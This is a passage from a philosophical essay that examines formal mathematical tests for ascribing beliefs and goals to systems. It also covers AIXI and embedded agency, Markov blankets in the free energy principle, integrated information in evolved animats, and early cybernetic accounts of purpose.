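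This is a good reason to think that the people and animals we meet are not look-up machines, but it doesn't answer Block's point about what belief *is*. If Dennett's test defines belief, a look-up machine would have beliefs if one existed. An interpretivist can accept that or add a requirement about inner workings. Lewis could add one fairly easily, since the physical facts about Karl include what is inside him and Lewis admits that he may have missed some constraints. But he would then be agreeing with Block that behaviour is not enough. Bennett's condition would not rule out the machine, because it excludes behaviour with too simple a mechanism, and a mechanism with a separate entry for every conversation is not simple in the relevant way.

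The machine also shows that an ascribed belief might not correspond to any single cause of behaviour. Suppose it talks as though it grew up in Leeds. To make it talk consistently as though it grew up in Cardiff, an engineer would have to change every listed conversation in which the subject could come up, because no single state in the machine guides all those answers. By contrast, if Karl learns that the milk has gone off, a single change in him may affect what he says, what he buys and whether he opens the fridge. Whether people's brains contain such shared causes is an empirical question that we can't settle just by predicting their behaviour.

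## Formal tests for beliefs and goals, and why they admit too much

Lewis and Dennett state in words what makes an interpretation fit a system, so people can disagree about whether a particular thing qualifies. Since 2021, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl, Simon McGregor and others have stated similar conditions mathematically, so there is a definite answer to whether a given interpretation fits a given system. The conditions are very easy to satisfy, which is awkward for a naturalist who hopes that the physical facts settle what someone believes and wants.

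### Reading internal states as beliefs

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) defines a *machine* as anything that has internal states and changes state when it receives an input. To interpret a machine, we choose some hypotheses about the world and say how probable each input would be if each hypothesis were true. We then assign each internal state a set of probabilities for the hypotheses, which is the belief we ascribe to the machine when it is in that state.

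The interpretation is *consistent* if every change of state matches an update by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Let $b_y(h)$ be the probability that we assign to hypothesis $h$ when the machine is in state $y$, and let $p(s \mid h)$ be the probability of input $s$ if $h$ is true. If $s$ takes the machine from $y$ to $y'$, we need

$$b_{y'}(h) = \frac{p(s \mid h)\, b_y(h)}{\sum_k p(s \mid k)\, b_y(k)},$$

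where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. In other words, two procedures must give the same belief. In the first, we let the machine change state and then look up the belief for its new state. In the second, we look up the belief for its old state and apply Bayes' rule to it.

One of their examples is a device that counts heads and tails. Suppose that it has counted 7 heads and 3 tails. We can read this state as a belief about the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. If we say that the device began by treating every bias as equally likely, the mean of its belief is now

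$$\frac{7+1}{10+2} = \frac{8}{12}.$$

We could instead say that it began with a slight leaning towards a fair coin, as though it had seen one extra head and one extra tail, which makes the mean 9/14. Both readings remain consistent whatever the coin does next, and nothing inside the device makes one more correct than the other.

We can also read the same state as a belief about which of two kinds of coin is being tossed. Suppose one kind lands heads three-quarters of the time and the other a quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first kind, and each tail divides them by three. If the odds start even, a surplus of four heads makes them $3^4 = 81$ to 1.

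| Reading of the counter | At 7 heads and 3 tails | After another head |
|---|---|---|
| Every bias was equally likely | Mean bias 8/12 | Mean bias 9/13 |
| Biases near a half were likelier | Mean bias 9/14 | Mean bias 10/15 |
| The coin is one of two kinds | 81/82 for the heads-heavy kind | 243/244 for the heads-heavy kind |

Virgo and colleagues first give the two-coin reading to a simpler machine, which stores only the difference between heads and tails. The reading also applies to the counter, because we can work out the difference from its two totals. By the same reasoning, a device that logs every input in order has a vast number of readings. For any hypotheses and starting probabilities, we can assign to each log the probabilities that someone using Bayes' rule would reach after seeing those inputs. A recorder with an endless tape would therefore have beliefs about anything its inputs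 could be evidence for.

None of these readings depends on where the inputs come from. If the "heads" signals came from a turnstile, the counter would still have a consistent belief about a coin. Virgo and colleagues intend this, because someone can reason consistently from a mistaken picture of the world. They leave open whether something outside the machine's dynamics, such as its designer's intentions or its evolutionary history, could favour one reading, as Dretske and Millikan would say it does.

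The definition also allows any change of state when an input occurs that the belief had ruled out, because Bayes' rule gives no answer in that case. Suppose a device starts unsure whether a lamp is red or green and becomes certain that it is red after one red signal. If a green signal then arrives, the device can go into any state, even at random, and the interpretation is still consistent.

The test is also too strict. Suppose a machine has some chance, however small, of jumping from any state to any other, whatever the input. For an input that the machine's present belief does not rule out, Bayes' rule gives a single new belief. But the machine could end up in any state, so every state must carry that belief. Such a machine therefore has only trivial interpretations, in which its belief never changes. If the counter had a one-in-a-billion chance of such a jump at each step, it would lose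 all the readings in the table, although it would still count almost perfectly. Real brains are noisy, so a useful test would have to allow approximate updating, which Virgo and colleagues leave for later work.

### Adding goals

The counter does not act on its supposed beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the test to systems that act. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker receives clues about a hidden state of the world and chooses actions that may change that state. Each combination of hidden state and action has a given reward. The best action gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

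A machine qualifies as solving such a problem if it meets two conditions:

- It has a consistent interpretation, in which its beliefs also take account of the effects of its own actions.
- In every internal state, its output is the best action given the belief we ascribe to that state.

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that E. J. Sondik solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states.

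Suppose the counter guesses each toss, choosing heads if it has counted more heads than tails and tails otherwise. It passes the test if we interpret it as trusting its sensor and wanting to guess correctly. After 7 heads and 3 tails, for example, it gives heads a probability of 8/12, so heads is the better guess.

But the counter also passes if we ascribe to it the opposite goal, of guessing wrongly, along with the belief that its sensor reports every toss the wrong way round. After 7 "heads" signals and 3 "tails" signals, it then gives heads a probability of 4/12, so heads is the guess most likely to be wrong. Every change of state still matches Bayes' rule, and every guess is still the best one for the ascribed goal. The same counter can therefore pass with either goal, as long as we change the ascribed belief to match.

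The test does exclude some combinations. If the counter guessed heads only when the number of heads was prime, we could not say that it trusted its sensor, thought the tosses independent and wanted to guess correctly. But the test compares a machine with the problem we ascribe to it, not with its real surroundings. The rewards need not exist physically, and the machine never receives them. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the hidden world. Biehl and Virgo accept this because they want to count a rational agent with a false model of the world as an agent, even though it may do badly.

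### Judging a system by its policy

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) describe a system only by its *policy*, without reference to its internal states. A policy is the full rule, possibly involving chance, for how the system would act after any sequence of inputs. They then imagine an environment that responds to the system's actions with new inputs and may send a success signal at each step. The system never receives this signal, and its supposed goal is for success to occur at least once.

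Such an environment represents a belief and a goal together, because it specifies both how the system takes the world to work and what it is trying to bring about. Ascribing this belief and goal to the system is *permissible* if its policy is optimal in that environment, meaning no other policy has a higher probability of success. Like the earlier tests, this one does not depend on the system's real environment.

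Every system has at least one permissible ascription. In an environment where success is impossible, every policy has zero probability of success, so every policy is optimal. By this standard, even a stone counts as optimally pursuing an impossible goal.

We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the policy to be the *only* optimal one, so that the ascribed belief and goal determine exactly what the system does. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy meets this requirement for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

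A policy that involves chance fails because it is a mixture of other policies. Suppose that a system turns left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. If $L$ and $R$ are the probabilities of success after turning left and right, its own probability of success is

$$0.3L + 0.7R.$$

An average cannot be higher than both of the numbers in it. So either always turning left or always turning right would do at least as well as the mixed policy, which is therefore not the only optimal one.

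For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment tailored to it. At each step, the environment sends the system a random input. It also sends a success signal with probability ¾, as long as the system has so far done exactly what the policy prescribes. After the first departure, the environment never sends that signal again. A system that follows the policy will almost certainly succeed eventually, because its chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(¼)^n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A system that departs at its third action gets only three chances of success, so it fails with probability $(¼)^3 = 1/64$. The inputs are random so that the environment has some chance of exposing any departure, including one that occurs only after an unusual sequence of inputs.

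Dennett's lectern fits this construction. The lectern stays put because it "believes" that if it ever moved, it would lose any chance of success. The theorem guarantees that we can make up beliefs to fit any deterministic system, including one that really does have beliefs, so Dennett could not distinguish the lectern from a real believer just by objecting that its beliefs were made to fit. McGregor and colleagues suspect that ascriptions like this will rarely, if ever, help explain what a real agent does. They also admit that their framework cannot rank one permissible ascription above another.

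They assume we know the whole policy, but in practice we see only a few of the things a person does and have to guess what she would have done in other situations. If many combinations of belief and goal fit even the whole policy, more observations of her behaviour cannot remove the uncertainty.

### How the ascribed beliefs must change

McGregor and colleagues also ask how an ascribed belief should change over time. If a policy is optimal in some imagined environment, then after the system acts and receives an input, the rest of the policy must be optimal in a suitably updated environment. Otherwise, a better continuation would have improved the original policy. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that we must also assume that success has not yet occurred, even though the system has no information about whether it has.

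Suppose a system needs to succeed at least once, and its first step succeeds with probability 0.9. If that step succeeds, action A would bring a second success. If it fails, action B would bring a first one. The system cannot tell which has happened. If it updated only on its inputs and its own action, it would be 90% confident that A would succeed. But A leaves its chance of succeeding at least once at 0.9, while B raises it to 1. The system should therefore act as though the first step had failed, much as someone who does not know whether her letter arrived may send another.

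We can avoid the extra assumption by ascribing a belief in an altered environment where success can come at most once. Every policy then has the same probability of success as before, and updating on inputs and actions alone is enough. The mathematics therefore guarantees only that one of the permissible beliefs at each step is a proper update of the belief we ascribed at the step before, not that the system "really" assumes it has failed.

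Even this guarantee can fail for systems with limited memory. Imagine a driver on a motorway with endless identical exits who wants to leave at the second one but cannot remember whether he has passed any. All he can do is leave at each exit with some fixed probability $e$. He succeeds if he passes the first exit and takes the second, which has probability

$$(1-e)\,e.$$

If the driver leaves at each exit with probability $e$, his chance of leaving at the second is $e(1-e)$, which is highest, at ¼, when $e$ is ½. After passing the first exit, he would leave at the next if he updated his belief, but he still leaves with probability ½. His behaviour therefore does not fit a belief that updates properly.

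For drivers without memory, however, choosing at random is the only optimal policy. So even random behaviour can be the only optimal policy for a goal once we take a system's limits into account. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits may eventually help explain why some ascriptions are better than others, though they have only begun to study this.

### Rocks, walls and programs

Computation raises a similar problem. Putnam argued that an ordinary rock runs any program of a certain simple kind, and John Searle that the wall behind him was running a word processor. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warming in the sun goes through four physical states. If A stands for "the first or third physical state" and B for "the second or fourth", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. If this is enough to run a program, we learn nothing about a brain from the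 claim that it runs one.

David Chalmers replied that running a program also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. If pressing a key would have taken the program from A to a third state, C, then a rock running that program must also have had some input that would have taken it to a state that stands for C. A map that fits only what the rock actually did gives us no reason to think it had such an input. This seems a good answer to Putnam and Searle, since a computer differs from a rock mostly in what it would do with other inputs.

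*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), which links the work of Virgo and colleagues to a principle in control theory, describes asking when a system has beliefs as similar in spirit to asking when it computes. But Chalmers's reply doesn't help much with beliefs, because the formal tests already meet his demand. A consistent interpretation must fit every state and every input that the ascribed belief allows, and a policy covers every possible sequence of inputs. The recorder with the endless tape would have been in a different state if it had received different inputs, yet we can still consistently interpret it as having beliefs about any hypotheses we choose.

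Putnam's argument works only if we ignore what the rock would have done in other circumstances. The formal tests take that behavior into account, but they let us choose what a system's states are about and what its actions are for.

### Why simplicity is not enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that we cannot separate a person's goals from her irrationality just by choosing the simplest combination of beliefs and goals that fits her behaviour. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore divide an explanation of behaviour into a goal and a *planner*, which is a rule for turning goals into behaviour and need not be rational.

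Any goal and planner that together produce a policy also describe that policy, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy either:

- The system wants to do exactly what the policy prescribes, and it is perfectly rational.
- The system wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and it is perfectly irrational.
- The system wants nothing, and its planner produces the policy regardless.

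A sensible account of why someone flips a switch cannot be much simpler than these, and it may be more complex. To prefer it, we need assumptions about what people tend to want or how they tend to go wrong. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. Researchers who use machine learning to infer rewards from behaviour generally make another, that they already know the environment. Both may be reasonable, but they do not come from the behaviour.

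The man's wish may still move his finger despite this underdetermination. The counter's state causes its guess whether we say that it wants to be right or wrong, and the man's neural state causes his movement whatever we call it. But we still need to explain what makes his neural state a wish for light rather than, for example, a wish for darkness combined with a false belief about switches. An interpretivist who relies only on consistency and optimality cannot explain this.

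### Ways to narrow the field

We could require the ascribed beliefs to match the system's real surroundings. The counter attached to a turnstile would then have no beliefs about coins. Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is a mathematical theory that treats living things as though they were inferring the causes of their inputs. According to Biehl and Virgo, much of the work on it imposes a similar requirement by deriving the system's model of the world from how its surroundings actually behave. But a model derived this way cannot be wrong about how the world works, and people often are. Biehl and Virgo keep the system's model separate from its actual surroundings for this reason.

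Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg proposed comparing two kinds of hypothesis about a system. On one, it is an agent pursuing some goal, and on the other it is a device that merely responds to inputs. We then ask which kind predicts its behaviour better. Suppose that an animal in a maze makes eight moves, and that "it is after the cheese" gives each move a probability of 0.9, while the best description of it as a device gives each a probability of 0.5. The evidence then favours the agent hypothesis by a factor of

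$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^8 \approx 110.$$

This improves on asking whether *some* goal fits, because a hypothesis gains no support from fitting if its rival fits just as well. But as McGregor and colleagues point out, the method assumes that we already have well-defined classes of agents and devices. If the class of agents includes every made-to-order goal, every deterministic device has a perfect match in it, and the verdict depends on how improbable we initially took such goals to be. We can therefore use the method to compare particular hypotheses, but not to decide which hypotheses to include.

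Zachary Kenton and colleagues ask instead whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires the man's switch so that it rings a bell. Once he finds out, he will look for another way to turn on the light. The lectern will stay where it is regardless of the effects, and the guessing counter will keep guessing by the same rule, so the test excludes both. It can also help identify a goal, since a man who liked flipping switches for its own sake would keep flipping this one after the rewiring.

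The verdict depends, however, on what counts as the system adapting. If a thermostat's heater became a cooler, the thermostat would make a cold room colder and would not correct this. But if heaters had always cooled rooms, its designer would have wired it differently. Biehl and Virgo note that Kenton and colleagues' definition takes into account how a system came to exist, whereas their own does not. This brings back the dispute over whether a moth's evolution, or the training of a network before someone copied it, can play the explanatory role that Dretske reserved for an individual's own learning.

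The theorem about deterministic policies still applies to this test. The man's policy already includes what he would do after learning that the switch rings a bell, and we can construct an environment that fits that policy too. But the test improves on McGregor and colleagues' framework by holding his goal fixed while we vary the effects of his actions. In their framework, each imagined environment comes with its own goal. A single ordinary goal that fits his behaviour across many changes is better evidence of what he wants than a goal constructed for one case, although "he wants to do whatever his policy prescribes" also fits every case.

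In 2025, David Abel and colleagues concluded more generally that whether something is an agent is always relative to a frame of reference. Speed is also relative to a frame, but it is not a matter of opinion, because two observers who measure different speeds can convert one result into the other. Similarly, the numbers that the classic theorems of decision theory assign to a person's preferences can be changed only in fairly simple ways, such as a change of scale like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But McGregor and colleagues say that the environments that specify a given policy do not seem to be related in any such simple way, and can be "of very different character". Until someone finds a rule for converting one ascription into another, calling agency relative to a frame mostly describes the problem rather than solving it.

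Ohmura and colleagues reject this whole approach. They argue that predicting behaviour by treating a system as an agent does not reveal the mechanism that causes the behaviour, and that the result may vary with how much agency the observer assumes. This is a fair criticism of tests based only on a policy, which cannot distinguish a person from Block's look-up machine if the two would behave alike. It is less fair to Biehl and Virgo, whom they also criticise, because Biehl and Virgo's test concerns the internal states that produce the outputs. But that test gives no reason to prefer one interpretation of those states to another.

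McGregor and colleagues themselves point out a difference between beliefs that policy-based ascription misses. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that it holds a number of biscuits whose square is 49. The two beliefs are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the framework treats them as one. To tell them apart, we would have to look at things like how long the person takes to answer a question and what mistakes they make, which depend on how their brain stores and processes information.

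## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

The formal tests for beliefs and goals apply to a system that already has inputs and outputs. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that a full account would first have to explain how to pick such a system out of the universe. Albantakis (2017) points out in *A Tale of Two Animats* that the mathematical laws governing physical processes do not distinguish an agent from its environment. When a man flips a light switch, for example, these processes run without a break from the dark room through his eyes, brain and finger to the lamp.

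We need to distinguish an agent from its environment to say that the agent acted. If someone bumps into a man and his hand hits a light switch, his hand turns on the light but he has not acted, because the movement began outside him. Similarly, he can sense the darkness only if there is a boundary between him and it. We can stipulate where this boundary lies, or try to find it in statistical relationships or in the pattern of causes.

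### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Marcus Hutter stipulates the boundary of AIXI, his mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes observations and rewards on another. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read or change.

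AIXI does not know what program its environment runs, so it considers every program that fits its observations so far. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also choose well later. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule for step $k$ of $m$ as

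$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)},$$

where $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, and the last sum runs over the programs $q$ that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. No computer could follow this rule exactly.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) calls this way of separating agent and environment "reminiscent of dualism". *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) compares it to a wall with two slits, one for incoming sensory information and one for outgoing motor signals. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also makes the comparison with dualism, calling AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because nothing that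 happens in the environment can overwrite its policy.

In this framework, an environment is a rule that determines observations and rewards from the agent's actions. It therefore cannot represent cases where the result also depends on how the agent works out what to do. In Soares's example, an agent faced with a box of ten prizes can take one, or it can do a very long calculation, crack the box open and take all ten. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Two agents could both choose to crack the box, and one would get ten prizes while the other overheated and got none.

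AIXI can in a sense represent its own destruction, though critics often say it cannot. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the probability AIXI gives to its own death, after which it would neither observe nor act. They prove that death in this sense is equivalent to entering a permanent state with zero reward. An agent of this type that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

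What AIXI learns about death is odd. Suppose it cannot decide between two environments that are alike except that one has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. If the odds start even, then after it survives 50 steps, the odds in favour of the safe environment are

$$1/0.9^{50} \approx 194 \text{ to } 1.$$

The odds shift this way even if the dangerous environment is the real one, because the only evidence for that environment would be AIXI's own death, which it can't observe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI eventually becomes certain that it will survive if it keeps acting as it has, though it may still believe that an action it has never tried would kill it.

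AIXI can represent the end of its observations, but not a change in the machine that chooses its actions. A patient who expects an anaesthetic to cloud her judgement can put off signing a contract until it wears off. AIXI could predict what it would see after a similar event, but it would always plan as though it will keep choosing perfectly. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI also cannot predict that people will update its code.

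### How far the comparison with Descartes holds

Descartes thought that mind and body are different substances, whereas Hutter describes agent and environment as machines of the same type. He notes that they are symmetric except that the environment gives the agent rewards. Elisabeth's question about how a soul could push a body doesn't arise here, because anyone who built an approximation of AIXI could make its input and output channels out of wires. AIXI resembles Descartes's soul only in that its model of the world leaves out the physics of the agent itself.

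The nearest thing to a second substance is AIXI's unlimited computing power. AIXI is uncomputable but assumes that its environment is computable, and Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the environments the first one models, so the usual proofs that AIXI will learn do not apply.

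Limiting computing power does not solve the problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor needs more than $t$ steps to simulate them, so it assigns zero probability to every environment that contains it.

This shows that one influential model of rational action omits some physical facts, but it is not evidence that minds are non-physical. The omission is often harmless. A chess program can leave its own hardware out of its calculations because the position on the board does not affect the processor. The omission matters when the environment can heat, damage, copy or reprogram the agent.

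### Agents inside their worlds

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. They call agents like Emmy *embedded*. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can also think about and change herself, because she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

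It is surprisingly hard to say how Emmy should compare her options. Suppose she can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, she assigns zero probability to taking the $5. Calculating the expected value given that she takes the $5 then involves dividing zero by zero.

An agent that reasons by proof can do worse. Imagine a program that takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so pays more than taking the $10, and otherwise takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". The program can reason as follows:

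1. If $P$ is provable, I will find the proof and take the $5.
2. I will then get $5, so the first half of $P$ will be true.
3. I will not take the $10, so the second half will be true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true.
4. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true.

By Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove step 4 can also prove $P$. So, given enough time, the program proves $P$ and takes the $5.

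This does not show that choices inside a physical world cause nothing. The mistake is to treat a logical "if" as a claim about what *would* happen. To decide whether the man's wish made a difference, we imagine a world in which he lacked it. An observer can do this even if the actual world is deterministic. Demski and Garrabrant lack a rule that would let an agent do the same for its own choices while knowing in detail how it will choose.

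Orseau and Ring put the agent into the world in two steps. First, they let the environment rewrite the agent's code and memory, while a separate machine still runs the code. They then remove the separate machine, so that the environment itself computes the agent. The value of an agent's history becomes

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\bigr].$$

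Here $\pi_t$ is the state of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, and $\rho$ is the probability that the world produces this state from the earlier ones. The utility $u$ measures how good the history is, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight given to step $t$. Actions and observations no longer appear in the equation.

Orseau and Ring's example is a square of cells in Conway's Game of Life containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 for as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy it, so a good starting configuration of the square has to detect and avoid them. Once the grid starts running, though, the heart may drift away from its original cells, and the boundary may blur or disappear. They admit that $\pi_t$ is then just a window onto whichever part of the grid the utility function uses, which could be all of it. They have removed the fixed boundary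 around the agent, but someone still has to choose which part of the grid that window covers.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can tell us much about intelligence. They study a smaller change to AIXI, in which the agent predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. When each reward copies the last action, this agent never reliably learns the pattern from some sequences of actions. They do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic environment.

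### Markov blankets

Judea Pearl introduced the term *Markov blanket* in the 1980s. A set of variables $B$ is a Markov blanket between inside variables $I$ and outside variables $E$ if inside and outside are independent given the state of $B$:

$$p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\,p(e \mid b).$$

Suppose that a room affects a light sensor, which affects a controller, forming the chain $E \to B \to I$. The room is dark half of the time, the sensor is right 90% of the time, and the controller matches the sensor 80% of the time. If we see only that the controller is in its "dark" state, the probability that the room is dark is

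$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

But if we know the sensor reads "dark", the probability is 0.9 whatever state the controller is in. The sensor is therefore a Markov blanket between the controller and the room.

Friston's free energy principle applies this idea to anything that persists, such as a cell or an animal. The blanket consists of sensory states, which the inside does not directly affect, and active states, which the outside does not directly affect. For each state of the blanket, there is an average internal state and a set of probabilities for what is outside. Friston interprets the average internal state as a belief that represents those probabilities. In our example, when the sensor reads "dark", the controller is in its "dark" state 80% of the time and the room is dark 90% of the time, so an internal average of 80% represents 90% confidence that the room is dark.

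The *free energy* of a belief $q$ is

$$F = \sum_e q(e) \ln \frac{q(e)}{p(e \mid b)} - \ln p(b).$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from the probabilities that the blanket state supports, and is zero if they match. The second is larger when the blanket state is more unusual. If the sensor reads "dark", the free energy is about 0.69 for a belief of 90% and about 1.20 for a belief of 50%. According to the principle, a persisting thing looks as though it is lowering its free energy, by improving its beliefs and by acting to stay in its usual states.

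The definition of a Markov blanket treats inside and outside alike, so we could equally interpret the room as having beliefs about the controller. A blanket alone therefore does not determine which side is the agent.

In 2021, Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that papers on the free energy principle use definitions of a Markov blanket that are not equivalent, and that some central mathematical steps hold only with further assumptions. They also gave counterexamples to the original result meant to connect a system's dynamics with inference. They argued that even where this result holds, it is not enough to justify interpreting the internal states as performing inference.

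A change to our example shows how the definitions can diverge. Suppose that the light in the room hardly ever changes, that the sensor's errors are independent, and that the controller stores the sensor's previous reading. The sensor is still the only link between controller and room. But if it now reads "dark", the room is about 99% likely to be dark if the controller has stored "dark", and only about 50% likely if it has stored "light". So the sensor's present state is not a Markov blanket, because the controller stores information about the room that the sensor's present state lacks. In 2022, Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Biehl argued more generally that inside and outside are rarely independent given only the present sensory and active states, but are often independent given the whole history of those states.

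Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr replied that the critique concerned an early formulation, and they set out restrictions on how the parts of a system may influence one another. The restrictions answer some of the objections but make the principle less general. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues examined simple linear systems and found that the required conditions held only for a very narrow range of parameters.

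Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in 2022. Pearl used Markov blankets to work out which variables one can ignore when making inferences in a model. Bruineberg and colleagues call these "Pearl blankets", and call the supposed real boundaries between organisms and their surroundings "Friston blankets". They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist. A modeller who includes different variables will find different blankets, and can find one around almost anything.

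Maxwell Ramstead, Dalton Sakthivadivel and Friston deny that they have confused a model with the thing it describes. They say the principle is openly a model, one that describes physical systems as though they were modelling their surroundings. This reply is consistent, but it gives up the hope of using the blanket to find where the agent ends. A defender could instead point to a real barrier such as a cell membrane, but then the membrane, which the cell builds and repairs, makes the boundary real, and the blanket is at most a sign of it.

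### A boundary made of causes

Albantakis looks for the boundary in how the parts of a system affect one another. She studied *animats*, simulated animals with artificial brains, which evolved in a world 16 units by 36. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and an animat could move one unit sideways at each step. To score well, it had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain had up to two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements in between, with no connections at first. Fifty separate populations evolved for 60,000 generations by mutation and selection, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

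The perfect animats behaved as though they wanted to catch small blocks and avoid large ones, but their brains were of two types. In six of the 13, some connections formed loops, so elements could affect one another in both directions. In the other seven, signals ran only forwards, from the sensors to the motors.

Albantakis compared the brains using *integrated information* ($\Phi$), a measure from a contested theory of consciousness. Roughly, $\Phi$ is the information lost when a system is cut in two in the way that loses the least. Information here means how much the present state of each part, alone or in combination with others, narrows down the system's previous and next states. If signals run only forwards, at least one part is unaffected by the rest, so some cut loses nothing and $\Phi$ is zero. A set of elements has a causal border if its $\Phi$ is higher than that of any larger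 or smaller set that overlaps it.

Albantakis examined a brain with loops in which two hidden elements formed such a unit. The sensors and motors lay outside it, because nothing inside the brain affected the sensors and the motors affected nothing inside the brain. A forward-only brain contained no such unit, although both types did the task perfectly. Albantakis describes the forward-only brain as a cascade of switches, around which any border would be arbitrary.

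She concludes that goal-directed behaviour does not show that a system is an agent in its own right. She also does not claim that the animats with loops had goals, since a unit of two elements can make very few distinctions. She does not think it would help to find that an animat's brain carries information about the blocks. Somewhat larger animats in a similar task carried about 0.6 bits of such information beyond what their sensors showed, but this is a correlation measured by an investigator, and the brain may not use it.

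The study is good evidence that different causal structures can produce the same success, as Block's look-up machine also suggests, but weaker evidence about which of these structures belong to agents. Albantakis accepts that a forward-only system with enough elements and time could in principle perform any task, though brains with loops need fewer parts and became more integrated when the task was harder. Someone who doubts that $\Phi$ measures what makes something an agent can accept all of her results and still count the forward-only animats as agents.

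A brain's states can also have effects when its $\Phi$ is zero. The hidden elements of a forward-only brain still move its motors. When the animat moves, its sensors are under a different part of the falling block, which affects its next move. This is a causal loop too, but it runs through the environment, and Albantakis's calculation covers only the brain.

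## Goal-directed behaviour as feedback

An animat's movements change what reaches its sensors, and this changes its later movements. In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that such a loop explains purpose if it corrects errors. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

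### Kinds of behaviour

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, count any change in a thing relative to its surroundings as behaviour. They then divide behaviour in four steps:

1. *Active or passive.* Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
2. *Purposeful or purposeless.* Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, which they define as a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation to some other object or event.
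3. *With or without feedback.* Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. The feedback is negative, meaning that it reduces the error. They reserve the word "teleological" for this class.
4. *Predictive or not.* An amoeba simply follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be.

A clock serves a purpose for its owner, but its movement is not purposeful because it has no final condition to reach, whereas a target-seeking torpedo does. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but does not use feedback, because the strike is over before a signal from the eye could alter it.

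Rosenblueth and colleagues say that they study only inputs and outputs and leave out a thing's internal organisation. This is hard to reconcile with their third step, which concerns how signals travel. But we can often test for feedback without looking inside. For example, we can find out whether a machine heading for a lamp is responding to the light or was only aimed at it by moving the lamp after the machine has started. The test works the same way whatever the thing is made of. Organisms contain large protein molecules and the machines of 1943 were mostly metal, but both showed the same broad classes of behaviour.

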